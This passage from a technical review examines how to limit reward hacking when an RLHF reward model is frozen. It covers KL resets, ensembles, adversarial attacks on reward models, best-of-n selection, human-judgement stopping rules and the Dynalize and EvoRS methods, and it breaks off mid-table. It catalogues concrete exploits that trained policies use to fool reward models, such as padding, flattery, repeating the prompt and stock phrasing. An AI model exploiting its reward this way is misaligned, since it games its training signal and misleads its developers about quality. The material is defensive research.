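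*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that even more of the improvement comes from the KL reference. The researchers kept the reward model frozen and moved the reference at regular intervals (reference resets). They trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt. On the summarisation task, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters. They made little difference for a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters (82.5% and 82.0%). On Pythia 1B, a frozen reward model with resets did at least as well as OCRM's reweighted one, although the figures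 aren't directly comparable because the algorithm differs and the researchers tuned the KL penalty.

The resets seem to do more than weaken the KL penalty. In theory, the best policy after one round has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Using that policy as the next reference gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$, and after $i$ rounds the result is the same as one long run with penalty weight $\beta/i$. But Ackermann and colleagues could not match the resets by weakening the penalty from the start or by reducing it to $\beta/i$ on the same schedule.

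Their own explanation is that a policy often exploits a reward model at a sharp peak, where a slight change in the response would lose much of the score. Long training after each reset tends to settle the policy in flatter regions. In a run with Pythia 1B, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell as the peaks became flatter, although the reward model's weights never changed. The policy had moved to responses that the reward model scored more accurately. The proof assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of discrete tokens, and the reward model can also be wrong in a flat region.

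Resets, like OCRM, did little for chat, so a developer of a chat assistant has little reason to expect much from either method. On the AlpacaFarm instruction data, three sizes of Qwen model scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty.

### Labels made from the policy's own responses

Labeling new responses from the current policy would directly address the lack of coverage. The simplest way to do this without people is to ask a language model which of two responses is better. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe online AI feedback, in which a language model labels the current policy's responses throughout training. The reward then depends on that model's biases, which the policy can learn to exploit.

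In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) tried to get labels from agreement among the policy's responses. After an ordinary round of RLHF, the policy answers each instruction ten times, and a small model groups answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response and a random answer from another group becomes the rejected one. The reward model trains on these pairs together with the old human comparisons, and policy training restarts from the supervised model.

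For a policy with 7 billion parameters, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% to 50.2% with a simulated annotator as judge, and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human judges. The test had 805 instructions, so each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points, and the gain with human judges could be due to chance. A second version, which created no labels, trained the reward model's internal representation to keep what two answers to the same instruction have in common and discard the rest. Its gain was slightly smaller.

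Lang and colleagues also checked the machine-made labels against the simulated annotator.

| Source of the label | Labels correct | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The policy judges two of its own answers | 52% | 46.0 |
| The existing reward model ranks two answers | 56% | 48.9 |
| Largest group among ten answers, no threshold | 55% | 48.7 |
| Largest group, at least half of the answers | 59% | 50.2 |

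Even the best labels were right only 59% of the time. If the mistakes were random, about 31 of these labels would carry as much information as one correct label. But the mistakes weren't entirely random, since preferred answers averaged 510 characters and rejected ones 449. Training on these labels could lead the reward model to score longer answers higher.

Agreement is also an odd standard for a policy that may have learned to exploit its reward. If the policy pads or flatters in eight out of ten answers, those answers may well form the largest group, and the method would label them as preferred. The threshold also removes many of the open-ended prompts for which developers most need a learned reward. For example, it removed a request for a five-word sentence about the writer's day but kept a request for synonyms of "tenacious".

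The OCRM researchers wrote their own version of this method and got poor results. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1%, against 62.9% for the frozen reward model, and varied widely between runs. With the larger Qwen model, it did worse than the frozen reward model on both tasks. It did better only in chat with Pythia 1B (23.6% against 21.3%). The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and Lang and colleagues didn't test summarisation. But the chat task used a shortened version of the AlpacaFarm data on which Lang and colleagues had reported their gain, so that gain doesn't seem to carry over easily.

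Other methods take the labels from an existing preference model. *West-of-N* (2024) uses such a model to label pairs of the current policy's responses, then trains a new reward model on both the human and machine-made labels. The labelling model can compare two responses side by side, even though policy training needs a model that scores one response at a time. This helps if the labelling model is more accurate than the scoring model. If both make the same errors, the new reward model will learn them too.

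*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* uses the reward model's own scores to label the best and worst responses in a group. Choosing the extremes makes sense when errors are independent. If quality and error vary equally, the scores order a random pair correctly 75% of the time, but they order the highest and lowest of ten correctly about 97% of the time. After long training, however, the top response may be the one that the reward model overrates most, and the new label repeats the mistake. The only information the method adds to the scores is the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response. It feeds these into the reward model so that the score can depend on how the policy has changed. The paper reports better policies with little extra computation. But hidden states contain no evidence about what people prefer, so they can't correct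 an error that was already in the labels.

### Training the reward model against the policy

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the reward model and the policy against each other. The reward model learns to score "golden" answers above the policy's latest responses, and the policy learns to raise its own score. A second term in the reward model's loss keeps its scores consistent with the old human comparisons. GPT-4 wrote the golden answers, one for each of about 20,000 prompts.

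After three rounds, the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons had risen from 63.0% to 67.6%, but its predicted probabilities had become less reliable. The researchers had to keep the old comparisons, since without them accuracy fell to 56.6%, too low to train a policy on. They also had to retrain the reward model from the same starting point each round. When they continued from the previous round's weights instead, policy training failed in the third round.

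The updated reward model also produced a better policy. A policy trained with DPO on its rankings beat its starting model in 74% of comparisons, compared with 69% with the original reward model. The paper doesn't test the method with PPO, which gives a policy far more opportunity to exploit a reward model.

The method assumes that a golden answer is always better than the policy's. This is reasonable for a weak policy but less so as the policy improves, and the reward model may then learn to recognise GPT-4's style. The video generator in *CORE* collapsed after similar updates taught its reward model to prefer real videos to generated ones.

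### Which constraints rule out each method

The table lists what each update requires beyond ordinary policy training.

| Method | Old comparisons | Reference-policy probabilities for old responses | Permission to change the weights | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Small model to group answers |
| *Adversarial Preference Optimization* | Yes | No | Yes | GPT-4, or another source of golden answers |
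| Language model as annotator | No | No | Yes | Labelling model |
| *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* | No | No | Yes | No |
| Moving the KL reference only | No | No | No | No |

An exhausted privacy budget rules out the first three methods, because each retrains on the old records. A developer with some budget left could run three rounds of OCRM with about 1.7 times the noise of a single training. With none left, the developer could have the privately trained reward model label responses to public prompts and continue training it on those labels alone, without further privacy loss. But the old comparisons would no longer keep the reward model from drifting, and *Adversarial Preference Optimization* failed without such comparisons. A rule requiring the developer to delete the old records creates the same problem.

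OCRM also needs the probability of each old response under the policy that wrote it, which many real datasets don't provide. Meta mixed its own comparisons with open-source ones for Llama 2, and Anthropic collected responses from several policy snapshots, so neither dataset has a single reference policy. Responses written by people have no such probability. A developer who expects the reward model to be frozen can prepare by storing the log-probability of each response in every new comparison.

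Some providers of hosted models contractually forbid customers from training competing models on the hosted models' outputs. This mainly matters when a hosted model labels responses or writes golden answers. A developer could avoid the restriction for golden answers by using the example answers from supervised fine-tuning instead. The model that groups answers for Lang and colleagues' method is small enough to run locally.

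Without new labels, it is also harder to tell whether any of these corrections has worked. In the experiments, a gold model, a language model or a person judged the finished policies, and the researchers could use those judgements to choose an exponent or a number of rounds. A developer without recent labels would have to choose these settings without such judgements. If the rule against new labels for training still allows them for testing, even a few hundred comparisons of the current policy's responses could expose a large failure before the developer relies on the corrected reward model.

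## What helps when the reward model's weights cannot change?

A developer who has to freeze a reward model can make it harder to exploit beforehand, limit how far the policy trains against it, and watch for signs that the score no longer tracks quality. Ensembles of reward models and a KL penalty have the best evidence, and in one study combining them worked better than using either alone. None of these measures removes an error that all the available reward models share. Finding such an error requires evidence from outside those models, so the developer should above all reserve a small set of human judgements for testing.

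### More data, and more varied data

A reward model trained on little data can fail quickly. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a policy with 3 billion parameters to do household tasks in a text game. A process reward model learned from games played by an earlier version of the policy to predict from each action how the game would end, and the policy then trained against those predictions. With a reward model based on 10,000 games, the policy's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after step 400, while the predicted reward kept rising. Choudhury also trained reward models on 70,000 games but gives no corresponding curves of success rate and predicted reward for them, so the experiment shows the danger of a small dataset better than it shows how much a large one helps.

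Variety in the comparison data probably matters as much as quantity, because comparisons of the reference policy's responses give little information about what a trained policy will write. A developer who knows the reward model will be locked can run one or two practice rounds first. In each round, the developer trains a policy against a draft reward model, has annotators compare its responses, and adds those comparisons to the final training data. Wolf and colleagues found that the early rounds of retraining helped most, so a developer may get much of the benefit of retraining before the lock begins.

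The fitting method can also allow for a shift. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains the reward model to do well even if the mix of comparisons changes, up to a set limit. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, improved as that limit rose to 0.2, then declined at higher limits because the method was guarding against too wide a range of shifts. However, Liu and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may not match how well a reward model works in policy training.

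Larger reward models also withstand more optimisation, as Gao and colleagues found, but they cost more to train and to run on every response.

### Attacking the reward model before the policy does

A developer can search for exploits in advance and train the reward model to reject them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with two reward models and an attacking policy. The attacking policy earns a high reward for a response that the target model scores above the starting policy's average but the second model scores very low. The researchers keep the responses on which the two models disagree most, pair each with an ordinary response, and label the ordinary one as preferred. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of attack and retraining,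 the attack no longer worked.

The attacks exposed faults in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attacker's response was the worse of the pair in 79% to 100% of cases.

A policy trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model, but its best quality was only slightly higher. The method took about three times as much computation as standard RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another. The search also misses exploits that fool both reward models.

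This method needs no new human labels, so it suits a developer whose labelling contract has ended but who can still change the weights. It is harder to use under a privacy budget. If both reward models are trained on the private records, two rounds require at least four trainings on those records, and each needs about twice the noise that a single training would need to stay within the same budget.

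Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use simpler attacks that swap characters or words, insert an unrelated sentence, or slightly shift the numbers that represent each word inside the model. For most of these attacks, training penalizes the reward model for scoring the damaged text above the original. Training against one kind of attack often did not protect against another, so they combined several. Policies trained with the resulting reward model hacked their reward less.

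### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. If their errors differ, a response that fools one of them will usually score lower with the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$: take their mean $\bar r$, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement,

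$$\bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The sum divided by $k$ is the variance of the scores, and the developer sets $\lambda$. Taking the lowest score and subtracting the penalty are both pessimistic rules, because disagreement between the reward models reduces the reward. The table shows the results of all three rules on made-up scores from three reward models, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

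| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Padded answer that fools one model | 4.5, 1.2, 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flattering answer that fools all three | 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the padded answer above the good one. The pessimistic rules reverse that order, but every rule ranks the flattering answer first.

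Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators and measured quality with a gold reward model. When they picked the best of 12,500 responses, pessimistic rules for combining the five scores avoided overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did not. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

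In PPO training, pessimism alone reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, stopping it took a weight of 0.2, which made the policy clearly worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into several reward models. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Combining five reward models built on the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and combining five built on separately pretrained models raised it to 90%. Few developers can afford to pretrain five language models, but many could combine reward models from different model families.

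Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some faults. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements.

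### Why a bigger ensemble stops helping

Suppose the errors of $J$ reward models each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The error of their mean then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found that four real judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This may be an underestimate, because the study measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks exactly like an error shared by all four.

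They also tested five judges on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. The ensemble's choices were correct about three percentage points more often than a single judge's, and no pessimistic or weighted rule clearly beat the plain mean. The model that wrote the solutions was right only 3% of the time, so modest differences could have gone undetected. Eisenstein and colleagues also found little difference between rules. The choice of models in the ensemble therefore seems to matter more than the rule for combining them, except perhaps when labels are very noisy.

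*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for policy training. As an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that the average reward model would produce. If that average is biased, the policy will have the same bias.

### Cheaper substitutes, and ensembles after a freeze

Running five reward models takes roughly five times the memory and computation of running one. With weight averaging, the developer fine-tunes several reward models from the same starting point with different settings, then averages their weights into a single model, so only one has to run. Hahm and colleagues tried one such method, WARM, on the policy they had built to use the word "AI" in its better answers. The word still spread during PPO, and faster than with two other reward models designed to resist hacking. The test was hard because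 the fault was in the preference data and all the averaged models had learned it.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves computation by giving the ensemble members a shared body and separate output layers, then taking the lowest score. Sharing the body probably makes their errors more alike. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses one model that produces both a score and an estimate of its uncertainty. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the score kept long training runs stable, though the result depended on the size of the penalty.

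These methods all require training before the freeze. If the weights are already locked, a developer may still be able to add other existing reward models, unless a licence or an authorised change plan allows only one specific model. The models' scores then need a common scale. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adding any constant to all of a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores for a given prompt leaves its predictions unchanged, so the lowest of several raw scores may mean nothing. One solution is to subtract each model's average score for the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.

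Another option is to penalise unfamiliar responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward when the reward model's internal features for a response lie far from those for the supervised model's responses. Calculating this distance requires only those features, so in principle a developer could add the penalty to a frozen reward model. The penalty also applies to answers that are unfamiliar because they are better.

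Privacy protection makes an ensemble less useful. If five reward models each train on all the private records, each needs about 2.2 times as much noise as a single model would. Averaging their scores reduces the noise by roughly the same factor, so the average has about as much privacy noise as a single model's score. Some of the disagreement between the models would also come from this noise.

### Tuning the KL penalty

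A stronger KL penalty limits how much the policy can gain from responses the reward model overrates, but it limits genuine gains just as much. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm from a reward error grows exponentially as the penalty weight $\beta$ shrinks.

Suppose 90% of the reference policy's responses are plain, with a score and a true quality of 0. Another 9% are better, with a score and a quality of 1. The last 1% are padded: the frozen reward model gives them 1.5, but their quality is −1. The earlier formula for the best policy gives these averages:

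| Policy | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.47 | −0.89 |

The score rises with each row of the table, but quality peaks at $\beta = 0.5$ and then falls sharply. Even at that peak, about half of the responses are plain. With an accurate reward model, the developer could have used $\beta = 0.1$ and got the better response almost every time.

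A developer can estimate such a table before any policy training, using only responses from the reference policy, their frozen scores and some human ratings of their quality. In the experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough to predict the gain in score. The estimate is much less reliable for small $\beta$, because a few high-scoring responses then carry nearly all the weight, and a rare fault may be missing from the sample. Real training algorithms also fall short of the best policy.

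### Constraints and caps

A developer can limit the KL divergence instead of setting a penalty weight, and then look for the policy with the highest average score within that limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the two approaches are equivalent, since each limit corresponds to some penalty weight $\beta$. The training software can raise $\beta$ when the divergence exceeds the limit and lower it when the divergence is well below the limit.

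A limit on KL divergence is easier to write into an audit plan than a fixed $\beta$, because its strength doesn't change if somebody rescales the reward model's scores. However, it rules out any improvement that requires the policy to move further than the limit allows, and the policy can still make rare, extreme errors while its average KL divergence stays within the limit. It also conflicts with moving the KL reference during training, because the policy's total distance from its starting point is then unlimited.

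The developer in the example could instead cap the reward by treating every score above 1 as 1. Padded responses would then receive no more reward than the better ones, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the average quality would be 0.80 instead of −0.89. However, an outstanding answer would also receive no more reward than a good one, so training would not push the policy to improve past the cap. A cap also doesn't help with bad responses that score below it. A sensible cap is the highest score at which better scores still mean better answers, according to human ratings.

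Choudhury reshaped the reward by changing what the reward model learned to predict. With only 10,000 games of data, ordinary training was unstable, and the policy's success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then based half of the prediction target on how much each action improved on the usual play of an existing policy with a 65% success rate. With this change, the trained policy's success rate rose steadily to 82% over 700 steps.

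The estimates for the existing policy came from 70,000 games, so the method used extra data as well as a new formula. Developers also have to apply it before freezing the reward model, because it changes how that model is trained. They could add a similar term outside a frozen reward model, but Choudhury didn't test that.

### Stopping early, or not training at all

Early stopping needs only saved checkpoints and a reliable way to tell which is best. Stopping in time would have avoided the collapse in *Cooper* and the 12-point loss in Choudhury's run. However, the developer gives up any improvement still to come, and one stopping point has to suit every kind of prompt, even though summaries may still be getting better when medical answers have begun to get worse.

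The developer can also leave the policy untrained and use the reward model to select among its responses. In best-of-$n$ selection, the reference policy writes $n$ responses to each prompt and the user sees the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 1.8 nats for 16 responses and 8.2 for 10,000.

Best-of-$n$ also limits how much more likely any response can become, which policy training does not do, even with a KL penalty. A response can appear in the output only if it was among the $n$ candidates, so selection can make it at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy invents a citation in one answer out of 10,000, then with 16 candidates the rate can't exceed 16 in 10,000, however badly the reward model overrates invented citations.

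Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-$n$ with PPO, GRPO and DPO on summaries and on safety. For any given KL divergence, best-of-$n$ came close to the highest reward any method could achieve, and the training methods fell well short. But they measured reward with the same score that best-of-$n$ used to select outputs, so the comparison doesn't show which method gives the best true quality.

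The main drawback of best-of-$n$ is computation, since every request requires generating and scoring $n$ responses. In one set of experiments, reaching the largest rewards took nearly 10,000 responses per prompt, which is impractical in a product. Best-of-$n$ also can't add skills that the reference policy rarely shows.

In Choudhury's results on 134 unfamiliar games, using the first reward model to choose the best of 16 actions at each turn raised the starting policy's success rate from 64.9% to 67.9%. Training against that same reward model raised it to 73.9%, and training followed by selection raised it to 84.3%. A moderate amount of training, combined with choosing among a small number of actions, may therefore be better than a large amount of either training or selection.

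Selection also changes the legal position, because a reward model that chooses each answer is part of the product. A medical device manufacturer would probably have to include the reward model in its submission. A licence that allows only internal use of the reward model might not cover using it in a product.

### Warning signs that need no new labels

When the reward models in an ensemble disagree strongly about a response, something is probably wrong with the response. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and a gold score. It was only −0.05 for the starting policy's ordinary responses, so disagreement gave almost no information about their quality. For responses from the attacking policy they trained, which caused far more disagreement, the correlation was −0.70.

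Low disagreement among reward models does not show that their scores are correct. If three models all give a response a score of 3, the response may deserve a 3, or it may deserve a 1 and all three may overrate it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. Choudhury found that an ensemble whose members were trained on separate parts of the data gave no warning of such an error, because every member's score kept rising.

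A second check is to compare the distribution of scores with the one at the start of the run. If 1% of the responses in the preference data scored above 3 and 30% of the current policy's responses do, the reward model is scoring mostly unfamiliar text. A sudden jump in the average score, as in *Cooper*, is a stronger warning. Successful training also raises scores, so neither sign proves that anything has gone wrong.

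Stock phrases and formats are often easier to interpret. Every 100 steps, the developer can have the current policy answer the same 1,000 prompts, then measure the length of the answers and count lists, common openings and passages copied from the prompt. If the share of answers with lists rises from 8% to 12%, the change is about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. A program that counts thousands of phrases needs a stricter threshold, since some will become more common by chance. Somebody then has to read examples and decide whether the change is an improvement.

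A language model can act as an independent judge if the developer is allowed to send it the responses, but it should not have learned from the preference data used to train the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a reward model trained on the same preference data and with a separate language model, and the language model revealed more reward hacking.

### A stopping rule

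Human judgements of the current policy's responses are the best evidence that training should stop. They can't be collected before training because the responses don't exist yet, so the developer sets aside annotators' time and a stock of unused prompts instead. The judgements must never be used for training. Each one should use a different prompt, because Tang and colleagues show that extra responses to the same prompts can't make up for having too few prompts.

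The most efficient test compares the newest checkpoint directly with the best earlier one. If the policy's win rate against the reference policy falls from 60% to 55%, then under the Bradley-Terry model the newest checkpoint would win about 45% of direct comparisons with the earlier one. Detecting that drop takes about 1,000 judgements. Measuring each checkpoint's win rate against the reference policy separately would take about 2,000 judgements per checkpoint, or 4,000 in all.

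These figures allow a 1% chance of stopping a run in which nothing has changed and an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The number of judgements depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Win rate of the newer checkpoint | Fall from 50% | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 2 points | 6,300 |
| 45% | 5 points | 1,000 |
| 40% | 10 points | 250 |
| 35% | 15 points | 110 |

A workable rule for one run would be:

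1. Plan at most five human checks, and fix the KL divergence at which each will happen.
2. Count stock phrases and compare score distributions every 100 steps. Bring the next check forward if a habit doubles in frequency or the average score jumps.
3. At each check, have people compare 1,000 pairs of responses from the newest checkpoint and the best earlier one, without telling them which is which.
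4. If the newest checkpoint wins 463 or fewer, stop and go back to the earlier one. If it wins 537 or more, it becomes the new best. Otherwise carry on and keep the old best for the next comparison.

If each of five checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm in the whole run is at most about 5%. A developer who planned only one check could accept a 5% risk on it and would need about 620 judgements. Keeping the best earlier checkpoint for comparison matters because a policy that loses two points between consecutive checks would pass every comparison with its immediate predecessor. Against a fixed checkpoint, the losses add up until the test can detect them.

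The rule lets training continue unless there is evidence of harm. In medicine, a developer might prefer to stop unless there is evidence of improvement, which means stopping whenever the newest checkpoint wins fewer than 537.

If each comparison takes a clinician three minutes, one check takes 50 hours and five take 250. A developer with less time could use 250 judgements per check to detect ten-point falls, which would catch a collapse but not a gradual decline. The product also needs a final test on cases not used in these decisions, because choosing the best of several checkpoints favours one that was lucky in its comparisons.

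### When the constraint also bars the test

Most constraints that freeze a reward model still allow this kind of testing. A privacy budget is a minor obstacle because the rule uses only a count of wins. If 1,000 people each judge one pair, random noise with a standard deviation of about 3 wins protects each judgement at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Chance alone varies the count by about 16 wins, so the added noise makes little difference. Recruiting new people for each check keeps each person's privacy loss from adding up.

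Records that must stay in a secure environment are manageable for the same reason. Clinicians can judge the responses inside that environment, and the staff who check exports only have to approve a single number for release. A licence that forbids changes to the reward model's weights does not stop people from reading the policy's answers.

Other rules can block the test. A clinic may have told patients that it would use their questions only for treatment. A data use agreement like MIMIC's may rule out a hosted judge. A provider's ban on using its model to develop competing models might cover using it to decide when to stop training them. The EU's AI Act may restrict tests on real users. Paid annotators and specially written prompts avoid most of these problems, although written prompts may miss what real patients ask.

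If no judgements of any kind are possible, the developer has to choose the limits before the run and can't correct them. A pilot on a similar public task can suggest a KL limit, but the developer should stay well below that limit because the right stopping point varies so much between reward models. Best-of-$n$ with a small $n$ is probably safer, because it limits how often rare faults can appear even when nobody is checking.

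## Can other signals make up for a frozen reward model's errors?

A developer who can't change a reward model can still change the total reward by adding penalties, written criteria or the output of a checking program. In the most direct test, a language model wrote penalties during training for habits that a frozen reward model overrated. The policy trained for longer without getting much worse, and it did better than the best checkpoint from training with the frozen reward model alone. But the added signals have errors too, and policies have learned to exploit written criteria and the language models that apply them. Some data rules may also stop a language model from reading the conversations it would have to judge.

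### Penalties for what the reward model overrates

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a method called Dynalize, which subtracts penalties from the reward model's score. The reward at training step $t$ is

$$R_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, n_t(x,y).$$

Here $r$ is the frozen reward model's score, and $n_t$ is the number of penalties on the current list that apply to the response. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

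Suppose a counselling assistant has two possible replies to a patient. One opens with "Okay, so" and asks three questions at once, and the reward model gives it 2.1. The other asks a single clear question and gets 1.4. If filler openings and stacked questions each carry a penalty of 0.5, the first reply's reward falls to 1.1, and training now favours the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.5 means that people would choose the higher-scoring response 62% of the time, so a single penalty can reverse only a mild preference.

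The list changes as the policy does:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model (the proposer) reads 32 recent responses along with their prompts and scores. Labels show which responses scored above the average for their prompt, since training reinforces those.
2. The proposer looks for flaws in the high-scoring responses and describes them so that a judge could check for them in a single response. A flaw has to appear in responses to at least two prompts. At most one new penalty joins the list each time, after a check for duplicates.
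3. A smaller language model (the judge) checks every training response against the whole list.
4. A penalty leaves the list when no response in a step triggers it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks. For counselling, the frozen reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. For creative writing, it had learned from people's choices between stories. The researchers measured quality with MindEval, which rates conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6, and with a creative writing benchmark scored out of 100.

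| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When policies were trained on the reward model alone, their scores kept rising while the quality of their responses peaked and then fell. The penalised policies got lower scores from the reward model but wrote better responses. Their average quality late in training was also higher than that of the best unpenalised checkpoints, so stopping the unpenalised runs early would not have done as well. Quality also fell slightly after its peak in the penalised runs, although measuring from the best of several noisy checkpoints exaggerates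 any fall.

Language models made all of these quality ratings. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and rated the conversations, so the policy may have learned to produce what GLM 5.2 rates highly. To check, the researchers had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Dynalize's late advantage was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2. A bias specific to GLM 5.2 is therefore an unlikely explanation, but language models may share biases, and no psychologist rated the results.

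Some of the penalties are also debatable. One applies when the assistant reassures a patient that an exercise won't be a burden, and another when it tempers an observation by inviting the patient to correct it. The psychologists whose preferences trained the reward model may have had good reasons to like both habits. In such cases, Dynalize overrides a human preference with a language model's judgment.

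### The habits that spread without penalties

In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% when the policy trained on the reward model alone. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty applied to that opening. In creative writing, almost every story from the policy trained without penalties eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

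More than 90% of the unpenalised policy's counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 behaviours that Dynalize had found. Its average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two for the penalised policy. On MindEval, the two policies differed most on the criterion for natural, unformulaic language, where the penalised policy averaged 3.66 and the unpenalised policy averaged 2.52.

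The habits also spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In creative writing, the share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. A developer who counts stock phrases only in final answers would miss this.

A reward model that scores replies one at a time may miss that most of them start with "Okay", which is harmless in a single reply. The researchers therefore tried training on longer conversations, in which the policy replied up to four times to a simulated patient and the reward model could see the earlier replies. The reward-model score still rose while the MindEval score fell, and stacked questions were again among the exploits.

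### Retraining on the discovered exploits

Dynalize produces a list of exploits with examples of each, which seems to be what a developer would need to repair the reward model. To test this in counselling, the researchers paired responses that triggered at least one penalty with penalty-free responses to the same prompts, and labelled the penalty-free ones as preferred. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

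A policy trained on the new reward model alone still improved at first and then got worse while its score rose. When the researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model, it found 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the earlier ones. New faults included one-word sign-offs such as "Night." and praise for the patient's insight as "really useful". But judging by their descriptions, about six of the 15 closely resemble old ones, including stacked questions and long restatements of what the patient had said, so retraining did not remove all the old exploits.

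This was a demanding test of retraining on known exploits, but it did not test retraining on fresh human judgements. No person compared the responses in each new pair, and the preferred one had to be in the top quarter of the old reward model's scores. The new labels could correct the listed faults, but they also trained the new reward model to repeat the old one's other preferences. New comparisons by psychologists might have worked better.

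Dynalize also improved results with the retrained reward model, so a developer who can retrain it may still want penalties between updates. However, Dynalize can respond only to habits that have already appeared, and the judge has to read every response.

### Changing the criteria around a fixed judge

Some developers use a language model as a judge instead of a reward model trained on preferences. They give the judge a *rubric*, a list of written criteria, and use its verdicts as the reward. Developers can change the rubric even if the judge's weights are frozen.

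*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric and the way it produces a score. Every five training steps, a language model called the designer checks recent responses and their scores for weaknesses in the scoring. It can propose rewriting a criterion, replacing a graded score with a checklist or a deduction for specific flaws, or changing how the parts combine. EvoRS then rescores the same responses under each proposal and adopts one only if it fixes the weakness without making sensible scores worse.

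In one experiment, a fixed 27-billion-parameter model served as the judge while a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained on writing and roleplay. Three other language models rated the results.

| Reward | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
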